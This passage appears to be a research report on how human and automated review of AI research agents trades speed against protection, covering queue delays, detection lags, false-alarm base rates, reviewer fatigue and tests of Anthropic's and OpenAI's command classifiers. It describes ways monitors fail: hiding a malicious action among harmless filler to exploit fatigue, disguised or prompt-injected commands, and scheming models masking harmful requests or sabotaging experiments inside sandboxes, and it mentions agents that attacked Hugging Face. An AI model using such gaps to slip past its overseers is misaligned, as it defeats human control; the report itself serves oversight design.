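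Requests also pile up overnight. Without the envelope, they arrive at 3.6 an hour and about 58 are waiting in the morning. Reading them takes more than 14 hours, so a single reviewer would never catch up. With the envelope, about 12 are waiting. Reading them takes just under three hours, or more than eight and a half if each takes 45 minutes. Even if the envelope lets a reviewer keep up easily during the day, the overnight requests can still take up the whole next day.

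Batched approval adds a wait that depends on the gap between sessions. With one session a day, a request made at a random time waits 12 hours on average. Two sessions 12 hours apart reduce this to six. The sessions at 9:00 and 16:00 in the earlier example leave gaps of seven and 17 hours, and because more requests fall into the longer gap, the average wait is about seven hours.

These figures already include the 5.3 hours lost overnight. A team that decides on requests one by one during office hours also loses those 5.3 hours. Sessions at 9:00 and 16:00 add only 1.7 hours to that, while one session a day adds 6.7. None of these figures include reading time. At 15 minutes each, the requests from one eight-hour day take more than seven hours to read, so batching helps only if reading requests together makes each one much quicker to read.

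### Compute lost when review runs in parallel

If the run and the review start together, the run doesn't wait, but some runs use GPUs before a reviewer rejects them. Suppose reviewers reject 3 percent of runs and reach each one 2.5 hours after it starts. The average loss is 3 percent of 150 minutes, or 4.5 minutes per run, which is 4.8 GPU-hours on 64 GPUs. In exchange, every run avoids a 2.5-hour wait. The loss counts only compute, not any harm a run does before someone reviews it.

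The loss is proportional to the rejection rate. At Bashi AI's rate of 5.2 percent, it would be 7.8 minutes. At Vercel, a web hosting company, reviewers requested changes on only 0.9 percent of the pull requests that its software had classed as low-risk, according to the company's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. At that rate, the loss would be 1.4 minutes. Both rates come from changes to code, where a reviewer who objects usually wants a correction rather than a fresh start, so they may overstate how often a team would discard a whole run.

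The loss is larger when the agent builds on unreviewed results. Between 18:10 and 9:10 the next morning, an agent can complete five three-hour runs. If a mistake in the first run also ruins the other four, a 3 percent chance of that mistake wastes an average of 27 minutes of run time per night.

Parallel review also doesn't reduce the amount of reading. The reviewer is still busy 90 percent of the time, and the agents can now send more runs because they don't wait for approval. If they send more than four an hour, the reviews fall further behind every day. Runs then finish long before anyone reviews them, so a rejection no longer saves any compute.

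### Dependent and independent work

Waiting for approval delays a project only if the next step needs the answer. Suppose six three-hour runs must go one at a time on the same 64 processors, a reviewer is always on duty, and each approval takes 2.5 hours. Without approvals, the six runs take 18 hours. If each run depends on the result of the one before, the agent can't write the next request until the previous run has finished, and the total is 33 hours. If the runs are independent, the agent files all six requests at the start. The reviewer approves the later ones while the earlier ones run, so only the first wait adds time and the total is 20.5 hours. If the agent has other approved work to fill the first wait, the processors are never idle.

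On 20 July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that supplied isolated environments for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. After the August restrictions on Astra, its processors were reassigned to other models. This kept the hardware busy, but the postponed Astra experiments did not run any sooner.

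Many uses of agents can tolerate delays. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in detail and found that only five needed to respond in real time. Seven involved human review with relaxed timing, and some systems batched requests hourly or overnight. A few minutes matter little when the same work would take a person days. In a chain of dependent experiments, however, each wait holds up a run that could already have started.

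An agent can also keep working on the assumption that approval will come. At Bashi AI, agents often built chains of pull requests, each on top of the previous one. On 14 October an agent merged the upper seven parts of an eight-part chain into the lowest part in 58 seconds. Because this changed the lowest part, GitHub canceled the engineer's approval of it, and the engineer then had to approve the combined change of 1,325 lines. After the team began requiring approvals, later edits canceled at least one approval on a quarter of its pull requests. In 29 of the 106 cancellations, the edit only brought in newer code from the main branch. One engineer called approving an unchanged proposal again "close to zero effort", but the request still waits until someone opens it.

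A reviewer could instead approve an experiment in advance, subject to a condition. In the morning, the researcher in the data-order example could approve the larger test to run only if the new order wins at least two of the three pairs. This removes the wait only if software checks the condition. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix.

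### Measured times and the limits of the model

The closest measurements come from code review, and they show waits much longer than the formula predicts. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, while the Linux kernel project tells contributors to wait at least a week before asking for a response. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed engineers who write software for scientists. Most got a final decision within a week, though many waited four to seven days for a first response. Since 84 percent of the engineers surveyed spent no more than five hours a week on reviews, congestion alone is unlikely to explain the delay.

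Vercel's figures show the same gap between the calculated and actual times. Before it changed its rules, pull requests in its largest repository took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merge, and each reviewer handled 13 a week. At 15 minutes each, that is a little over three hours of reading a week, and the formula gives a mean time of about 16 minutes. Nights and weekends would add about 15 hours if people submitted changes at random times, and less if they submitted them during the day. The rest was presumably time that reviewers spent on other work or authors spent revising. Vercel concluded that capacity had never been the bottleneck for its critical changes, and that the problem was how it allocated reviewers' attention.

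The company then let an AI agent approve low-risk changes, 58 percent of the total, and the average fell to 10.9 hours. Large risky changes still needed a person, but their first review came after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. In the model, too, an envelope shortens the wait for requests outside it. The peak time for merging moved from the afternoon to between 6 and 10 in the evening, which suggests that people had been waiting for reviewers to be at work. Vercel sells the agent it used and reported these results itself.

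At Bashi AI, the median time from opening to merge rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the team made approval mandatory. Manji treats these figures only as context because weekly merges almost tripled and the team changed its testing and merging procedures at the same time. Reviewers gave a median of 6.5 approvals a day, or 1.6 hours of work if each took 15 minutes, so here too they don't seem to have been near full load unless their reviews took much longer.

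*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. In the model, doubling the load from 45 to 90 percent raises the mean time from 27 minutes to 2.5 hours. At the company, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to completion peaked at about 66 hours, and at about 114 hours for changes on which a person commented. AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge.

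Very short merge times can also mislead. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that accepted performance improvements written by agents merged in a median of 0.03 hours (under two minutes), compared with 2.65 hours for human-written ones. Two minutes is hardly enough to read a change, so many of the agents' changes probably merged with little or no review.

Review time is the hardest input to replace with a real figure. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average of around 20 minutes for a review by its AI agents, close to the invented 15, but that figure doesn't measure how long a person needs. A team could measure this by recording when each request arrives, when a reviewer opens it, and when the decision comes.

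The model also makes assumptions that don't hold for research work. Agents may submit many requests at once, which lengthens the line. The model's averages apply once the line has settled, which takes roughly 95 working hours, or about 12 working days, at 90 percent load. Until then, waits are shorter if the reviewer starts with an empty line.

The least realistic assumption is that the length of the line affects neither how long a review takes nor how careful it is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models approval fatigue, in which the reviewer ends up approving requests without reading them. Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a rational reviewer checks fewer AI outputs when the line is long, because each check delays everything else. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the 90th-percentile time came back down in early 2026, but mainly because more changes bypassed close human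 review. The share of changes that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the changes that did receive one took longer than such changes did before the rise in volume.

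## Modelling the protection each design gives up

Prior approval stops a bad run only if the reviewer notices that the run is bad. A lead who approves every request without reading it delays the work and prevents no bad runs. Let d be the share of bad requests that a reviewer notices. If d is 0.6, prior approval stops six out of ten bad runs. When a run starts before review, the reviewer also has to notice the problem in time to stop it. As before, figures without a source are invented.

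### Noticing in time

Suppose an agent copies a password into a log that everyone at the company can read. The copy does no damage by itself. The damage comes when someone misuses the password, perhaps ten minutes later and perhaps next month. Let H be the average time between such an action and damage that nobody can undo, and assume that the damage is equally likely to come in any hour in which it hasn't come yet. If someone able to stop it learns of the action after a detection lag of L, the chance that they are still in time is

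exp(−L / H)

The protection from later review is then d × exp(−L / H), where prior approval gives d. With an H of 24 hours, about 4 percent of such actions lead to damage in the first hour, 4 percent of the rest in the second hour, and so on. For a daily batch review, the lag can be anything from zero to 24 hours, depending on when in the day the agent acted. The average over all those lags is (H / 24) × (1 − exp(−24 / H)), with H in hours. The table gives the share of prior approval's protection that remains if the later reviewer is equally attentive:

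| When someone learns of the action | H = 1 hour | H = 24 hours | H = 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 15 minutes | 78% | 99% | over 99% |
| After 1 hour | 37% | 96% | 99% |
| After 15 hours | under 1% | 54% | 91% |
| At a daily batch review | 4% | 63% | 93% |

The 15-hour row is close to the overnight review in the data-order example. The daily batch does a little better because some actions happen shortly before the review session.

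Besanson's escalation deadlines assume a fixed window in which people can undo the action. If the window is exactly 24 hours, a daily review always comes in time, whereas the formula above, which treats the window as random, gives a 63 percent chance. A fixed window suits cases with a known limit, such as a storage system that keeps deleted files for a set number of days, while a random window suits the leaked password example.

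The lag also depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the earlier queue, a reviewer who is busy 90 percent of the time reaches a decision after a mean time T of 2.5 hours, and some requests take much longer. If the run starts at once and the bad action comes right at its start, the chance of a timely review is H / (H + T). That is 91 percent when H is 24 hours and 29 percent when H is one hour. If the reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time, T doubles and the chances fall to 83 and 17 percent. A long queue delays the team under prior approval, but under parallel review it reduces protection, which is easy to overlook because the agents keep working.

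A single average time to damage can overstate the protection that review gives. Suppose half of all bad actions do their damage at once, such as sending private data outside the company, and the other half take 48 hours on average. The overall average is 24 hours, so the formula predicts that a review after one hour catches 96 percent of bad actions in time. The true figure is 49 percent, because the review comes too late for the first half. A team therefore has to sort actions by how fast they do damage, and require prior approval for the fast ones or block them.

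The later reviewer may also notice more or less than the earlier one. Someone who reads a finished run can see the logs, the results and the code as it ran. If d is 0.3 for a proposal and 0.6 for a finished run, later review prevents more harm than prior approval if the lag is shorter than H × ln(0.6 / 0.3), or about 0.69 H. That is 16.6 hours when H is 24 hours and 42 minutes when H is one hour. A large volume of material can lower d. When Anthropic used an agentic search to find break-ins in roughly 141,000 transcripts, the search missed some, and an incident from January came to light only in August. Researchers can measure d for people who approve actions, as in a test described by the software developer Willison, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command partway through a session.

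Under batched approval, work still waits for the reviewer, as it does under prior approval, so protection is lost only if she reads twelve requests in a session less carefully than she would read them one by one. An envelope gives up her chance of noticing any bad run that falls inside it. If an envelope covers 80 percent of runs and bad runs are as common inside as outside, 80 percent of the reviewer's protection is gone and the software limits have to make up for it. If only one bad run in ten falls inside, the loss is 10 percent. Covering more runs saves more time, but the protection lost depends on how many of the bad runs are covered, which the person writing the envelope has to guess.

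### Rare bad runs and false alarms

Escalation gives up protection in a different way, because a trigger decides which runs a person sees. Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 10 are bad. The trigger has a recall of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, which sounds very good. It flags 9 of the 10 bad runs and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The reviewer gets about 109 alerts, and 9 of them are real. In general, if a share b of runs is bad, r is the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

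b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so the result depends mostly on the false alarm rate f. In the example, raising the recall from 90 to 100 percent adds one real alert, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent removes 90 false ones.

People tend to forget the base rate, which is how common something is in the first place. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this point to software that detects computer break-ins. Its example is a site with a couple of dozen users that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two attempted break-ins. Even a detector that catches all 20 must flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flags one in 1,000, about 2 percent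 of its alarms are real, and Axelsson writes that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off. He also repeats burglars' advice to get past an alarm system during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Reviewing 109 alerts to find nine bad runs is still a good use of a reviewer's time. At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 18 hours, while reading all 10,000 requests for four minutes each would take 667. A flagged run is also more than 80 times as likely to be bad as a run picked at random. But the reviewer may get used to dismissing alerts after a hundred false alarms. If she dismisses half of the real ones, the system catches only 4.5 bad runs in ten, even though the trigger's recall is still 90 percent.

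Detectors built for AI agents show the same pattern, though their published scores often don't reflect it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test cases in eleven evaluations of such detectors. They then trained their own detectors to use records of tool calls to recognize agents hijacked by hidden instructions. One scored 0.879, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2 percent of sessions contained attacks. Varying the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious changed the result by a factor of three.

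*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a detector of failed agent runs with a false alarm rate of 10 percent and a recall of 63 percent. In the test data, 87 percent of the runs had failed, and nearly all the runs it flagged were real failures. With the same error rates, a quarter of the flagged runs would be real failures if 5 percent of runs failed, and 6 percent would be if 1 percent failed. On the 10,000 runs in the example, it would catch about six bad runs and raise about a thousand false alarms. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. That is sensible, but the number of bad runs that get through then depends on the team's size.

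Some benchmarks do correct for how rare bad cases are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behavior before it happens, assumes that 8 percent of cases are bad, based on the rate of malicious requests from users. It counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least three quarters of the bad cases and at least 70 percent of its flags are correct. A monitor that just meets both conditions has a false alarm rate of about 2.8 percent. If only one run in a thousand were bad, fewer than 3 percent of that monitor's flags would be correct.

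### New failures and harmful sequences

A team usually writes a trigger after something has gone wrong. For example, it adds a rule about downloads after a job downloads a file from a public site. The next bad run may do something that no rule covers. A trained detector has a similar weakness, because it learns whatever separated the bad cases from the harmless ones in its examples, and that may have little to do with what made them bad.

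Abbasi and colleagues tested this by training detectors on one set of agent records and trying them on another. None ranked the new records better than chance, although one kind of detector had scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the second set alone. In both sets, surface features such as fixed attack phrases distinguished the bad cases, but the phrases differed between the sets. Detectors that relied on tool names also did badly when agents used tools that were missing from the training data, which would happen often in research because people keep building new tools.

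In the example of 10,000 runs, suppose three of the ten bad runs are of a new kind. If the trigger is no better than chance at recognizing them, it flags them about as often as it flags harmless runs, 1 percent of the time. It then catches about 6.3 of the ten bad runs, not the nine the team expects. The number of alerts falls from 109 to 106, a drop nobody would notice.

A more general trigger would catch more new kinds of problem, but Axelsson pointed out that widening a pattern also brings more false alarms. A language model that judges the record has some advantage because it doesn't depend on past cases from the same source. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. It scored 0.930 on the second set without training on either set. When they ran it on an openly available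 model, its own decision rule would still produce about nine false alerts for every true one at a 2 percent attack rate.

A trigger that judges each action correctly can still miss a harmful sequence. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes a public file and pushes the file to a shared repository, each of which is normal on its own. In a research setting, an agent might open the graded answers from an old evaluation, which it is allowed to do to analyze errors, then write practice questions, train a model on them and report that the score on the evaluation has gone up. If the practice questions repeat the old answers, the score is worthless, but a reviewer who sees only the training request would see nothing unusual.

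The trigger therefore has to track an agent's earlier actions. For example, once an agent has opened the graded answers, software could mark everything the agent writes afterward and escalate any training run that uses any of it. This adds false alarms, since most agents that read the answers do so for honest reasons. Agents can also split a sequence of actions among themselves, and then the mark has to stay with the files as they pass from one agent to another.

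Checking every action raises the false alarm rate per run. If a run has 50 actions, the trigger has a 1 percent false alarm rate per action, and the errors are independent, 39 percent of harmless runs will raise at least one alert, or about 3,900 in the example. Keeping the rate at 1 percent per run would require a rate of about 0.02 percent per action. A vendor's false alarm rate therefore means little unless the vendor states whether it is per action or per run.

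### A reviewer who gets tired

So far d has been fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes that d falls as requests accumulate, because each request makes the person a little worse at reading the next. Under that assumption, it examines how many actions software should pass to a person.

The data are 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. The author labeled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. They deliberately favored hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions and 23 disguised attacks, such as an encoded delete command. A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a small language model for the rest. Actions run if they score below a threshold and otherwise go to a reviewer.

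The paper first looks at the guard without fatigue. It assigns a cost of 50 to letting an action run that should have been blocked, 5 to letting one run that needed approval, and 1 to escalating a safe one. With these costs, the cheapest policy is to escalate almost everything. To let nothing dangerous through, the guard has to flag nearly all the safe actions too. A good deal then depends on the person at the other end, whose reliability the paper models as

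r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further request then costs two percentage points, until after 40 more the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five. The paper calculates what share of the dangerous actions ends up running, either because the guard let them pass or because a tired reviewer approved them:

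| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two thirds of actions. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who has to read all 125 actions reads the last 60 at the lowest level of reliability. Escalating 64 percent leaves 80 actions to read, with only the last 15 at that level, but the other 45 run without review, and some of them are dangerous. If the guard escalates less than the best share, its mistakes outweigh what the fresher reviewer catches.

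In the same model, an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless filler. If the guard escalates 88 percent of routine actions, 50 filler actions give the attack a 40 percent chance of approval. If a higher threshold reduces escalation to 26 percent, the attack fails until there are about 100 filler actions, and its chance of approval reaches the same ceiling of about 80 percent by 250. These results assume that the guard still escalates the malicious action at the higher threshold, but a disguised action might avoid escalation.

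The paper presents these results as consequences of its assumptions, and the peak follows directly from them. If reliability stayed at 100 percent, escalating everything would let nothing through. The assumed reviewer also never recovers. The labels are uncertain too. The paper used a language model to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe while the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

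The setting is much more like the sandbox requests described earlier than like approving experiments. A lead who decides on a dozen training runs a day would never reach a capacity of 25, and she can rest overnight. She also knows the project and spends minutes on each request. Dangerous actions make up two thirds of the paper's data, while bad experiments are probably rare, so the figures of 64 and 72 percent aren't a guide for a research team. If nearly all runs are harmless, a decent guard would escalate a far smaller share before it lost much protection. The general result does apply to the earlier case of sixteen agents that each send a request an hour, where the reviewer passes 25 in the first 94 minutes.

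Field data support the direction of the effect but suggest it happens more slowly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent. The average number of comments per review fell by 22 percent, and the comments got shorter. Comments dropped most among the reviewers who became more approving. In the same repositories, approval of changes written by people went down, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

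These reviewers drifted over months, while the model's reviewer collapses within an afternoon, and 28 percent of them became stricter. The agents may also have improved during the period, which would make approving more of their work reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to check this. They think the drop in comments points to habit more than to well-earned trust. The median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so the reviewers became slower and apparently less thorough.

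Some experimental evidence supports reviewing fewer cases more carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which targeted escalation caught about 15 percent more true cases than blanket oversight at the same 1 percent false alarm rate. It explains that a fixed amount of attention spread over every case leaves little for each. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that questions compete for the same person's time, so one that an agent could have answered itself may delay one that only a person can answer. In its model, the best time to ask depends on how many searches for the answer have failed, how available the person is and what the other agents need.

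### Losing influence over the direction of research

All of these calculations treat oversight as a way to catch bad runs, but people also review research to steer it. Another objection to asynchronous review is that reviewers can't steer work they see only when it is finished. They can accept or reject it, but the agent has already chosen what to try, what to drop and when to stop. This may do little harm when a task has a clear goal, because the reviewer can check the result against it. Exploratory research has no such test. Its value lies partly in choosing between lines of work, where an experienced researcher's judgment counts most, and agents tend to scale up an early result before anyone has understood it. If a company also sees its reviewers mainly as a bottleneck, the natural next step is to remove them.

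Part of this objection also applies to prior approval, since a person who approves a request every few minutes isn't steering anything. Some researchers also expect agents to acquire good judgment, in which case an agent that departs from the plan may have found something better. However, Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less hands-on work can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. They also note that automation could free up time for more oversight, but that companies may use that time to make their models more capable.

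One reply is to limit the reviewers' load. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose a maximum sustainable number of reviews per person for each level of risk. A team would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers look at them and how often they overrule the agent. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This protects d but reduces speed. OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can do the opposite and adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer service agents when staff are scarce, according to *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. A research lab that raised its thresholds in the same way would get less protection in its busiest weeks, probably without anyone deciding that it should.

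A limit is only useful if the team knows how much its reviewers catch, and real cases are too rare to measure this. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest planting test cases among the approvals, such as outputs with a known fault or replays of past near misses. For past cases, people first decide the right answer without time pressure, and the team then compares it with what reviewers decide under a normal load. Chan and colleagues propose a harder version, in which an AI system is told to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, and the company records the share of attempts its oversight detects. They add that a model told to misbehave may do so differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

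Estimating reviewers' catch rate precisely takes many planted cases. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 58 and 92 percent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71 to 87 percent. A hundred extra cases is almost as many as the 109 alerts in the earlier example, so a small team would have to spread them over months. Reviewers who know that some alerts are tests may also read all of them more carefully. This improves safety, but the measured rate then applies only while the tests continue.

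Planted cases measure whether people catch faults, but they are a poor measure of whether people set the direction of research. Reid and colleagues' suggestion of setting aside a proportion of decisions for people comes closer to addressing direction. They argue that this keeps people engaged, maintains their skills and produces training data for the AI systems. They don't say which decisions to set aside, and that choice matters a lot for steering research. Suppose an agent runs one experiment, follows it up with three, and follows up each new experiment with three more, for four rounds of follow-ups. That makes 121 experiments. If people decide on a random tenth of them, about two thirds of their decisions will concern the last round, which has no follow-ups. If they decide on the first experiment and its three follow-ups, they make four decisions, and each decision on a follow-up determines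 whether a branch of 40 experiments goes ahead.

Mistakes in early decisions also spread furthest, since an error in the first experiment can invalidate everything built on it. A person needs more than four minutes for such a decision, and the capacity limit has to allow for that time. She also needs real alternatives, because if the agent drafts the three options and summarizes the evidence for each, she chooses only among directions the agent thought of. Chan and colleagues' proposed survey of high-stakes research decisions includes a checkbox for this case.

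## Controlled tests of human approvers and automated reviewers

The calculations so far used invented values for d, the share of bad requests that a reviewer notices. Controlled tests, most of them from 2026, have measured d for human and automated reviewers.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest test had 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports it in support of making auto mode the default in the company's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then tries a safer route or asks the user.

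Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

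The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Another 110 got past both. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

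With a sample this large, chance alone would move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way, but the figure is still a poor estimate of how a team lead would do. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer who knows which database matters might have stopped more of the commands. But people who know they are being evaluated may also read more carefully than usual.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized, or how many testers got past 50 prompts. People who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Some field evidence favors habit, though. Among reviewers who covered several coding agents, Yu and colleagues found that approval rose by about nine points for each of three agents, which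 is hard to explain by one agent getting better. But fatigue can account for only a small part of the failure, because these testers let 83 percent through when they were fresh. The model of approval fatigue described earlier instead starts with a reviewer who catches everything.

The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a separate figure for the classifier, which blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's employees. There is no such figure for the testers.

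The decisions also concerned single commands. A person can recognize a clearly dangerous command without knowing the project, but finding the fault in a bad experiment, such as a weak baseline or a dataset that contains the test answers, takes minutes and some knowledge of the work. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. Its post lists none of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resembled what the classifier was built to block.

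The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if people read rare, serious requests more carefully than routine ones, and the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### Automated reviewers on harder cases

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the cases used to test it. Before the August experiment, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, it missed 5.7 percent.

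In those tests, reducing false alarms also led the classifier to miss more overeager actions. The classifier works in two stages: a fast filter that errs toward blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6 percent of overeager actions and blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut wrongly blocked actions to about 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

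Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a pilot meant to develop methods for testing monitors of coding agents (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks in this set that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version caught.

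Anthropic reported that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 percent. The result on the unseen set is the better evidence, since a company can always fix the cases it has been shown. Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. It gives no false alarm rate for the strengthened classifier, so we don't know how much harmless work the classifier blocks.

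An independent test gave a much worse result. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorized. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81 percent across 128 scenarios and says many risky actions never reached the classifier. The test came before Apollo's pilot, so the current version may do better. It is still relevant to research agents, because an envelope that permits "small experiments on data order" is similarly unclear about what people have authorized. Named datasets and numerical limits would help both the automated reviewer and the scheduler.

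OpenAI published scores for Auto-review, its automated reviewer, in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetic cases because real traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3 percent of actions caused by prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads. These actions were attempts to run foreign code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added deletion and tampering, the rate fell to 90.2 percent, although they often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it let through weren't serious. The reviewer scored 96.1 percent on a hard public benchmark, but refusing any action in the session counted as a catch, which is easier than refusing the harmful one.

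OpenAI measured friction by running Auto-review on requests that its employees had approved in March. Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of them. This measure treats the employees' approvals as correct, which is doubtful if they read prompts as Anthropic's testers did. It also provides little information about how often a refusal is correct, because overeager requests are rare. If one request in a thousand were overeager, only about one refusal in eleven would be correct at these rates. OpenAI can tolerate this because a refusal rarely stops the work. In more than half of cases, the agent finds an acceptable alternative on its own.

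Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". OpenAI's testers found cases in which someone could mislead it, and the company doesn't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. It also says that Auto-review is no defense against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model might make a harmful request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor. A research agent does most of its work inside the sandbox, so a sabotaged experiment might never trigger a review.

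Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' reviewers on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, trying each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the test can hardly measure what the classifier adds. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 percent of the time without Auto-review and 5.83 percent with it, a reduction of about 70 percent. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

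### People approving an agent's actions

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test how people approve AI experiments. The independent studies use office work, travel, shopping or short programs, mostly with volunteers or paid participants who had no stake in the result. A few compare arrangements that resemble the four designs.

The closest controlled test is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the person.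 The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action. These were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews, person decides the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
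| Person writes rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, rules set in advance blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and the time they saved was not statistically significant. They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

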